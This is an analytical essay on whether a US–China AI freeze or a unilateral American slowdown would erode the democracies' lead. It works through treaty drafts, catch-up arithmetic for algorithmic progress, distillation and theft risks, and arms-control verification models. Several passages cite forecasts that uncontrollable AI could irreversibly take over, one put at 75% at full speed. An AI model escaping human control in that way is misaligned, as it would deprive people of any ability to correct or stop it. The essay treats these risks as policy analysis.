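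The treaty would let existing models keep running. The drafters wanted people to be able to keep using services such as ChatGPT, and they accepted that nobody could recall models whose weights were already public. The American lead would therefore survive in the models that American companies had finished before the treaty took effect, and China could not train an equal from scratch without breaking the limit.

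It could, however, distil those models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of text. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, the amount used in DeepSeek's experiments, takes roughly 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about a sixth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. American companies could also distil their own models, with access to the hidden reasoning that outsiders lack. Even so, the ban on large training runs makes the old models look like a stronger barrier than they would be.

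### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because if a treaty limits only C or only A in the equation, capability can keep rising through the other. They cite an estimate that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary home computers became a problem. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have saved about two years of normal algorithmic progress by itself.

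The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The drafters think this is possible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. They admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could still work undetected on an alternative approach to AI.

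The research ban brings the draft closest to a hold-in-place freeze. If it worked, neither side could improve its methods, and each side's old models would stay as good as they were. But the draft would let knowledge pass between the parties. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show the technical body all the training code and data, and that body would pass everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take data off the site, but they could remember what they had read.

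The chip provisions are mixed for the leader. Sales of AI chips between members would normally get approval, so the treaty itself would not stop China from building up its stock, though US export controls could if they stayed in place. Transfers of chip-making machines would need the consent of both governments, so the United States could block sales that would help China make its own advanced chips. The two governments could also agree to limit the world's yearly chip production so that nobody could prepare for a sprint. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters.

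### Why the drafters accept losing the lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and they kept this admission in the version they presented at a conference in 2026. They may overstate the loss in the first years, when American companies would still have the best existing models and the most chips. The United States would immediately give up the ability to turn those chips into better models. The rest of its advantage would shrink as the old models aged and China learned from them.

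They accept this because they think racing is worse. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, a risk no government would tolerate from a nuclear power station. They also think the lead provides very little safety, because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, far less time than they think alignment needs. And they don't expect anyone to benefit from winning, since a superintelligence that its builders cannot control would be as dangerous to the winner as to everyone else.

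They separately answer the worry about authoritarian rule. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving one to ten people in control of it. They consider that a greater threat to freedom than the monitoring their treaty requires. This is a fair point about power within a country, but it only partly answers people who fear a Chinese lead, because they may dislike the idea of ten Americans controlling a superintelligence and still think the Chinese government would be worse.

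The case for giving up the lead is strongest while the treaty holds. If nobody can build superintelligence, being six months closer to it is worth much less. The case is weaker if the treaty collapses, because the race would then resume with the United States in a worse position than before. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen. A government might suspect a secret project abroad and have to choose between trusting the treaty and building superintelligence itself. If the treaty broke down after five years, the outcome would depend heavily on what each side had done with its chips and researchers in the meantime.

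## How fast can a follower catch up when only computing power is frozen?

If the leader stopped improving and methods kept improving at past rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in 7 to 27 months. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. A freeze would probably slow that improvement, but nobody knows by how much.

### The catch-up formula

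Let g be the follower's share of the leader's effective compute, and let r be the factor by which better methods multiply the follower's effective compute each year. After t years the follower has g × r^t of the leader's level. It draws level when that product equals 1, which gives

t = ln(1/g) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A follower that starts at a quarter of the leader's level and doubles its efficiency every year needs two years.

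Carlsmith calculates how long a rogue developer would take to catch up if it kept working while the leader paused. He takes the rate of progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. A developer with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 doublings in efficiency to catch up, or 27 months. With 1%, it needs 6.6 doublings, or 53 months. A hundredfold disadvantage therefore takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one, which weakens the position of a leader that relies on having far more chips.

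*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval), so a developer with 10% of the leader's computing power might need anywhere from 15 months to four years to catch up.

The formula assumes that the leader's best model does not improve, as would be the case under a common ceiling at the leader's level. If a treaty froze only chips and let both sides build whatever they could, the leader's models would improve too, and the follower would gain only if its methods improved faster than the leader's. If the follower's methods improved sixfold a year and the leader's threefold, the follower's share would double each year, and it would need 40 months to get from 10% to parity.

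### Newer and faster estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about six times a year. They scored 179 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta used the same recipe for all the models in a generation. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The weakest part of this calculation is k, which is based on only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and using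 Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one. The full range is from no gain to 50-fold.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI treaty draft. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given score fell. The median across score levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average using weights he chose himself was almost 60-fold.

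About seven and a half months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, its Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed that model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. This is a real example of the 10% case, although Alibaba built both models and could reuse everything it had learned.

Scher's figures are noisy. The gain at individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and Scher expects 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200. A critic commenting on the post called the method unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast a gain of nearly 13-fold in a year for one score level. The 10% follower would need 11 months to catch up at the critic's rate and nine at Scher's, so the difference hardly matters here.

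Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 estimate and the sixfold one, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimates tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table applies each central estimate to three starting shares.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Months to parity from 10% | From one-sixteenth | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | 27 | 32 | 53 |
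| The same estimate, rounded | 3× | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 15 | 19 | 31 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 | 8 | 13 |

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It therefore leaves out later training for step-by-step reasoning, which Epoch AI reports was equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in compute on some science and mathematics tests. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, which learn from a larger model, because the count omits the compute used to train that larger model. Scher includes them because a real follower would learn from whatever models it could.

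Scher also measures a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models. It is harder to measure because nobody knows what the old methods would have achieved with today's compute.

Catching up is usually faster than reaching a level first. The follower knows that the goal is possible, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of Scher's levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. A week is too short for a tenfold improvement in AI methods to explain that difference.

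Other parts of the measured speed aren't real progress. Developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. Newer models also generate more reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

The catch-up rate is the more relevant one for a freeze in which the leader stays still, but past figures may be too high. A company that matched a 2024 model in 2025 could learn from 2025 models that were better than its target. During a freeze, a follower would have no model better than its target to learn from.

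How long China would need to catch up at these rates also depends on its starting share, which is a sixteenth without distillation and a quarter with it, on the Institute for Progress's figures. The two slower estimates mostly leave distillation out, so China should start from a quarter. It would then need 16 months at 2.8 times a year, or nine months at six times. Scher's rates already include distillation, so China should start from a sixteenth and would need 12 months or eight, depending on which of the rates applies.

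The estimates therefore range from 8 to 16 months, which is closer agreement than the yearly gains suggest. In the worked example, where chips also multiplied, the follower needed 6.5 months to reach the leader's starting level. On these numbers, freezing chips alone would delay parity by about two to ten months.

### Would methods keep improving?

All these results assume that a freeze on computing power does not affect research. Whether that holds depends on how many chips researchers need to test their ideas.

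*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it uses the original paper to estimate the total compute behind the experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The paper that introduced the transformer needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of a training run would begin at 250 times that amount of compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those required many chips for a short test.

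Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit of eight H100 chips, half the size of the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. Barnett concludes that neither caps on compute alone nor American export controls are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

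The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so it understates the compute that research used. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully. The compute behind a typical innovation has grown about two and a half times a year. At that rate, the median would be around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap that would have been harmless to research in 2020 might slow it considerably by then.

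Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much computing power each innovation saved by training small models with and without it. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested on transformers together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

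The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. It needed about eight times less compute to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

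On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was a couple of discoveries whose benefits grew each year because companies kept adding compute. A freeze would stop that growth. At a small fixed scale of 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in a decade, or about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the follower with 10% of the leader's compute would need almost eight years to catch up. A real follower would have vastly more than 10^16 FLOP, and a new idea as good as the transformer would help it at whatever scale it had. But the same idea would help the leader more, and researchers who could run only small experiments might never notice how good it was. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

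Their evidence is thin for such a large claim. The biggest model they trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and Epoch AI points out that the argument extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Their evidence also ends in 2023 and leaves out later training methods. Ho suspects that most of the gains come from better data, meaning carefully filtered text, examples written by other models, and practice tasks sold by specialist firms. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which fits Ho's explanation better. A freeze on chips would not stop a follower from buying or cleaning data.

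The findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. People can invent important methods on a few chips, but they need a lot of compute to find out which ones matter and to benefit from them. How much a freeze slows a follower therefore depends heavily on its design. If each country kept its current chips and bought no more, Chinese laboratories could still run large experiments, and their methods might improve almost as fast as before. A low cap on every training run, as in the MIRI draft, would stop those experiments. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces both the work on capabilities and the compute available for experiments.

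### When AI systems do the research

AI could have the opposite effect by speeding up research, because a freeze on new models would not stop existing ones from doing it. Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods, which makes the systems better at research. The loop accelerates if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, and dies out if efficiency less than doubles. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

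Ho thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he once did, mainly because methods may not improve quickly without growing amounts of training compute. He still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme case where automated research improves efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. In that case, the follower with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in about ten weeks, and the one with 1% in less than five months.

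The leader would have better AI systems for doing research and more chips to run them on. But under a common ceiling, it could not use their discoveries to build a more capable model, while the follower could use its own discoveries to improve until it reached the ceiling. Chinese models' strength in autonomous programming would also help China catch up, since AI research is mostly programming. ChinaTalk argues that this is the area where Chinese models are closest to American ones and have learned most from them.

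### Copying a leader that has stopped

A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in another's slipstream. These companies can distill models, buy cheaper data, read blog posts, or hear about ideas at parties in San Francisco. Spies can also steal research secrets or the model itself.

In a normal race, the leader has usually built a better model by the time a follower has distilled the current one, and a stolen model loses its value within months. During a freeze, the best model stays the best for years, so the follower can collect its outputs slowly enough to avoid detection and try again whenever a defence fails. A single successful theft would immediately bring the follower level, at least in model quality. Safeguards that were adequate for protecting a lead of a few months would have to work for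 the whole freeze.

Copying is much less useful for getting ahead than for catching up. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach an existing capability with less compute but doesn't give them higher ones. A stolen model is only as good as the original, and the leader already has any methods that leak. Programming is a partial exception because a computer can test whether code works. A Chinese laboratory can start from an American model's solutions and then train its own model by trial and error, which might make it better than the American one.

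In other fields, a follower that had caught up would need its own research to go further, and its progress would probably slow from the catch-up rate to the rate at the frontier. It could still pull ahead quickly. If its effective compute grew sixfold a year, a follower that ignored the ceiling would have twice as much as the leader less than five months after catching up. At 2.8 times a year, it would take eight months.

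### A few years, but not decades

Carlsmith still thinks limits on compute are worthwhile. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years and perhaps longer, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world, especially if the coalition tightened the limits as methods improved. He considers those first years the most valuable for safety research. But China might need only eight to 16 months to catch up, so the United States could lose its lead in model quality even if the limits served their purpose.

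Carlsmith considers the difficulty of restricting research a serious and potentially fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades. The arithmetic supports him. If efficiency tripled every year, the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years to hold capabilities steady. A single H100 can do that much computation in under five hours.

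## What happens to the lead if only democracies slow down?

If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't, the United States would probably lose part of its lead. It is less likely that the United States would fall behind, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress and would slow too. Nobody has measured how strong that dependence is, and much of the disagreement about a unilateral slowdown comes from different guesses about it.

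### Amodei's limit

In his September essay, Amodei sets a limit on how far democracies can slow down without China's agreement: they can give up only as much time as they are ahead. If they go further, he warns in a passage quoted by Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

Suppose the lead is L months of normal progress, and the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed. If the follower carries on at full speed, the lead lasts for

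T = L / (1 − s)

months. A seven-month lead would last seven months if American companies stopped completely, 14 months if they worked at half speed, and 35 months at 80% speed.

The formula assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, but Amodei's own proposals imply that Chinese companies don't find all their own methods and data. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, and limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. If Chinese companies progress faster by learning from American models, they should slow down when there are fewer new ones to learn from.

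The limit also leaves open how much of its lead the United States could safely give up. Several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how large it would need to be.

### How much does China's speed depend on America's?

The formula needs one more term. Let d be the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader's progress. The lead then lasts for

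T = L / ((1 − s)(1 − d))

months. If d is one half, each of the times above doubles. If d is 1, the follower can never go faster than the leader and the lead doesn't run out.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have weaker models to distil, and worse models and methods to steal. By the formula, these figures imply that d is between one-third and two-thirds. The project doesn't show how it arrived at a year, so this range only restates its guess more precisely.

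mtslive's *America First* considers a value close to 1. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow AI everywhere, and nobody would need a treaty. The article admits that this is speculation and that its evidence is mostly social media posts. It suggests a useful thing to measure, which is how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

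d probably changes as the gap closes. A Chinese company that is seven months behind can already learn from better American models, and it could keep doing so for a while after American companies stopped advancing. It would slow down mainly as it ran out of better models to copy. The United States might therefore lose its lead quickly at first and then more slowly.

### Restricting compute or automated research

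ChinaTalk examines how two kinds of American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. In the first, the government limits what companies use to make progress, such as their compute or the AI systems that do their research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The main reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute causes a fairly short delay. The Institute for Progress equates each doubling of compute with 3.25 months, so American companies would lose 3.25 months by giving up half their compute and 6.5 months by giving up three-quarters. A loss of 6.5 months would erase about the whole observed lead unless China also slowed down. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks reasonable for a cut of about half, but a much deeper cut would be a gamble that China's dependence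 would slow it down too.

These are the losses from a single cut, assuming American compute then grows as fast as before. Under a fixed cap, the loss would increase every time China doubled its compute.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. It argues that America's real advantage is its compute, which it puts at nine times China's. It compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese one that has equally good models but 3.5 times less compute. The American laboratory would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. It could match the Chinese laboratory's pace with under a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety and security or to rebuild its lead.

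The American lead is vulnerable to copying. A Chinese laboratory that does its own research and also learns from American models advances faster than one would expect from its chips alone, so an American company that only matched that laboratory's own research could still lose ground.

Parrack's second argument is about how many copies of its models each country can run. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, in its economy and if necessary in its armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and American companies together used the same amount of compute for theirs, the American companies would have 17 times as much left over as China. This makes losing the lead in model quality less alarming, as long as the United States keeps its lead in chips.

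### Holding models back before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this would not slow capabilities, but includes the scenario because American regulation seems to be heading that way.

Suppose learning from American companies gives China about six months of progress, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen.

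Two extreme cases show why, starting from ChinaTalk's gaps of seven months with public American models and nine with unreleased ones.

- If Chinese companies depended entirely on American releases, their models would also arrive six months late. The public gap would stay at seven months, and the gap with unreleased models would grow from nine months to 15.
- If Chinese companies did not depend on American releases at all, the public gap would shrink from seven months to one. The gap with unreleased models would stay at nine.

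The best Chinese model would not get closer to the best American one in either case, but the lead would be less useful. An unreleased model can help its developer with research, but it cannot help factories, hospitals or most of the armed forces. Customers might also buy Chinese models that looked almost as good. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money, though it doubts that all of that money would go to Chinese competitors. If the loss were large enough, American companies would buy fewer chips and their unreleased models would improve more slowly.

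Kimi K3's weak results at hacking are slight evidence that Chinese companies were unable to copy Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. A shortage of chips could also explain the results.

### A domestic plan that would also slow China

The AI Futures Project would prefer an agreement with China, but it argues that the United States should be ready to slow down without one. It sets out four options, starting with the easiest to introduce:

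1. A temporary pause on improving the best models, including unreleased ones. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code companies would publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
3. A rule that companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
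4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors with access to each company would estimate.

The project would choose the second or third option and eventually move to the fourth. It is confident that slowing down aggressively makes sense at about the time when companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that time range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before then.

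The second option could erase the leader's advantage. The project assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, for an effective total of 10%. If a company had previously spent half its compute on capabilities, this would be a fivefold cut. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, that would set the company back about seven and a half months, slightly more than the average lead.

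The third option would remove a different advantage, the better AI that American researchers can use in their work. If unreleased American models are about nine months ahead, an American researcher limited to nine-month-old AI would have roughly the same help as a Chinese researcher using the best Chinese model. The United States could run many more copies, but its models would be no better than China's.

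One of the project's replies to the fear that China would win is that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That requires enough warning, and an American agency cannot test a Chinese model that it doesn't know exists. The project accepts that slowing down alone can gain only about a year, whereas an international agreement might gain years or decades.

The other reply is that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government, so racing ahead could give China the same capabilities almost immediately. If they improved their security while they slowed down, they might have a larger lead later, when AI was more powerful. Parrack makes the same argument and cites RAND's finding that companies would probably need help to defend themselves against a state. The risk of theft is a good reason to slow down only if companies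 use the time to improve their security.

In the project's example, AI advances over a year and a half from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With limits on risk that still keep the United States ahead of China, the chance falls to about 40%. The project is highly uncertain about these numbers, but uses them to show how large a benefit it thinks would justify giving up part of the lead.

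### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most of the safety rules that American legislators have considered are much milder. In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten how much they would reduce the lead. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

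Alexander put the cost of the tests at about $25 million per company, roughly a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including staff, complexity and delay, might be nearer 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for independent audits and checking chip locations. With this 2% overhead, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

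Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a drop from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage would shorten the lead by three to six days. If the costs were higher than he estimated, at 10%, the loss would be about two and a half weeks to a month. Some rules might increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and location checks would make chip smuggling harder.

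Alexander's estimate does not cover a pause, limits on compute like those of the AI Futures Project, or rules on how businesses use AI. He thinks rules on business use could do more harm, because China hopes to win by putting AI to work faster. His example is a Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and employers would have to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year.

### What could make the loss larger

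The optimistic estimates all assume that China remains short of chips. Without that shortage, a limit on American compute would be much more dangerous. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports, citing the Institute for Progress, that nearly a quarter of China's computing supply is rented remotely and another fifth comes from smuggled chips. New American rules make it far harder to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, and Tencent's president has said that the company will train its models more slowly.

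Chinese factories will struggle to fill the gap in advanced chips soon. Hindustan Times reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of AI memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, and that only a fifth of the output is usable. According to Alexander, China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chip production. For a slowdown of a year or two, American export policy is therefore a bigger threat to the American lead than Chinese manufacturing. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage from between ten and 30 times to about two times. A drop from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by seven and a half months under the Institute for Progress's conversion, far more than any of the safety rules Alexander considered. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026,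 describes the United States as still undecided between a deal with China and strict enforcement.

mtslive notes that Chinese companies pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now rely on. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would keep inventing. ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and that American companies can adopt good Chinese ideas too. This is persuasive for the present, but a long slowdown would lead to fewer new American ideas and make China's own research matter more.

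Some forms of fast-following don't depend on new models. Lawfare gives the example of OpenAI, which took the lead using the transformer design that Google published in 2017. Holding back a model doesn't stop a company's researchers from publishing or talking about how they built it, or data suppliers from selling the same training material to Chinese companies a few months later. These channels matter most in the release-delay scenario, where American companies keep producing new methods and commissioning new data. If American research slowed, there would be less to publish and sell.

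A loop in which AI speeds up AI research could turn a short delay into a large disadvantage. Amodei says such a loop is starting across the industry and that progress has been drastically faster since about summer 2026. If effective compute doubles every 3.25 months, a company that loses a month ends up with about 80% of the effective compute it would have had. If the loop shortened the doubling time to one month, the same delay would leave it with half. If a rival entered the loop first, it could pull further ahead every month.

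But a slowdown that uses up only part of the lead still lets the United States enter the loop first. More chips would also let it run more AI researchers. The timing therefore matters more than the total length of the delay. The AI Futures Project prefers to save much of the delay for late in the loop, when each extra month reduces the risk most and more capable AI can help with safety research. A mistake about China's position would also be hardest to reverse then. Slowing down early might leave the United States with less of a lead at that stage, unless it had greatly improved its security in the meantime.

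### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the hacking incidents are the closest thing to a real test of slowing down alone, but they were partial:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that it was preparing to release. Axios reported in August that this lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
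- Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October.

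Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. On this view, a company might lose no time by moving at a steadier pace, because it would avoid accidents and the stops needed to deal with them. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether going more slowly would have prevented OpenAI's accidents, and the company may have needed better security instead.

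No evaluator appears to have measured how the pauses affected the gap with China. The effect of a two-week pause would be almost impossible to detect. Even if every American company had stopped for two weeks and China had not slowed down, the lead would have shrunk by half a month, far less than Epoch AI's estimates vary from one Chinese model to the next. The American frontier also kept advancing. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

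Later reports give no sign that China gained. In November Ahmed reported that the gap might widen, and an article in Mint in December still put Chinese companies around six months behind. But tighter chip controls or the crackdown on distillation could have hidden a small Chinese gain. Chinese companies also need time to use what they learn from an American model to build their own, so any effect of the autumn pauses might not appear until 2027.

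## Why might democracies lose ground under a freeze that both sides sign?

A democracy could lose ground under a signed freeze if the other side cheated and hid it for months, and the response was then slow. Cheating is harder for open societies than for closed ones, and elected governments have often reacted weakly to violations. But part of the disadvantage that critics blame on democracy comes from being ahead, and some features of democracy make an agreement easier to reach.

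### The case against signing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the current version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. They think China wants limits on AI for two reasons. First, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They add that a country that complies stops learning about the technology it has given up, while a country that cheats keeps learning.

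They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and move as fast as possible at home.

Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail because the hostility that makes rivals want limits also stops them from agreeing on any that matter. Opponents of arms control often say that treaties are possible only where nobody needs them. Because Gray's argument applies to any two hostile states, it could explain why a freeze would fail, but not why the democracy would do worse than its rival.

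### Who can keep a secret?

To break a freeze secretly, an American government would need a company's engineers, members of Congress and the press to stay silent. More than a thousand AI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, so many of the people who would have to do the forbidden work want restraint. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, while Chinese engineers have no comparable protection and no free press to talk to.

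This asymmetry is real, but it depends more on how open a country is than on whether it holds elections. Germany began to rearm under elected governments in the 1920s, in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. When the editor Carl von Ossietzky published an article about it, a German court sent him to prison.

Openness also has an advantage. China can learn a lot about American AI from newspapers, court filings and company announcements, so it needs fewer inspectors to believe that the United States is complying. The United States has to rely much more on spies, satellites and inspections to check on China.

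### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a bargaining model to explain why rivals seldom limit their arms even though both would save money. One country might secretly build a weapon, and the other watches it. In each period, a cheat pays a cost k and has a probability λ of finishing the weapon. If it doesn't finish, the other country detects the attempt with probability τ. Inspections raise τ. Leaving out a discount factor that is close to 1 when periods are short, the first country keeps its promise if

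[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most the watching country can offer as a reward for good behaviour. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being punished. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The inspectors then need at least a one-in-three chance of catching an unfinished attempt. If the weapon were twice as valuable, with G at 100, they would need an 89% chance. A freeze on AI would need very good inspection if both sides believed that a more capable model could bring military dominance.

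But inspectors who search a base for a forbidden weapon also learn how to attack the base. Beyond some level of inspection, the inspecting country would gain more by using what it had learned than by keeping the deal. A treaty is possible only if inspectors can detect cheating without learning enough to make the inspected country unsafe.

In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, neither would be worse off militarily than without a treaty, and both would save the cost of the race. So even if Dodge and Hochberg are right that China intends to cheat, a treaty could still work if inspectors could see enough to detect cheating.

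According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is more dangerous for a closed state because it has more to hide, including corruption and dissent in its army. In a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, much of what inspectors would see is already public. A closed state is therefore likely to refuse strong inspection. The democracy loses ground if it accepts weak inspection to get the closed state to sign.

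Some historical evidence supports the model. Coe and Vaynman report that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even when he had no forbidden weapons left, because he feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. But Britain, a democracy, also resisted inspections between the world wars to avoid exposing its military weaknesses.

The United States may have more to fear from inspectors than its openness suggests, because its most valuable AI secrets are the methods and models inside the data centres they would visit. This risk comes from being ahead, so an authoritarian country in the lead would face it too.

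### What inspectors could see in AI

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspection cannot work for AI because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change. The section containing this argument offers more assertion than evidence, and Anthropic's Claude largely wrote it, according to a note at the end of the paper. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, also considers reliable verification nearly impossible, because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify.

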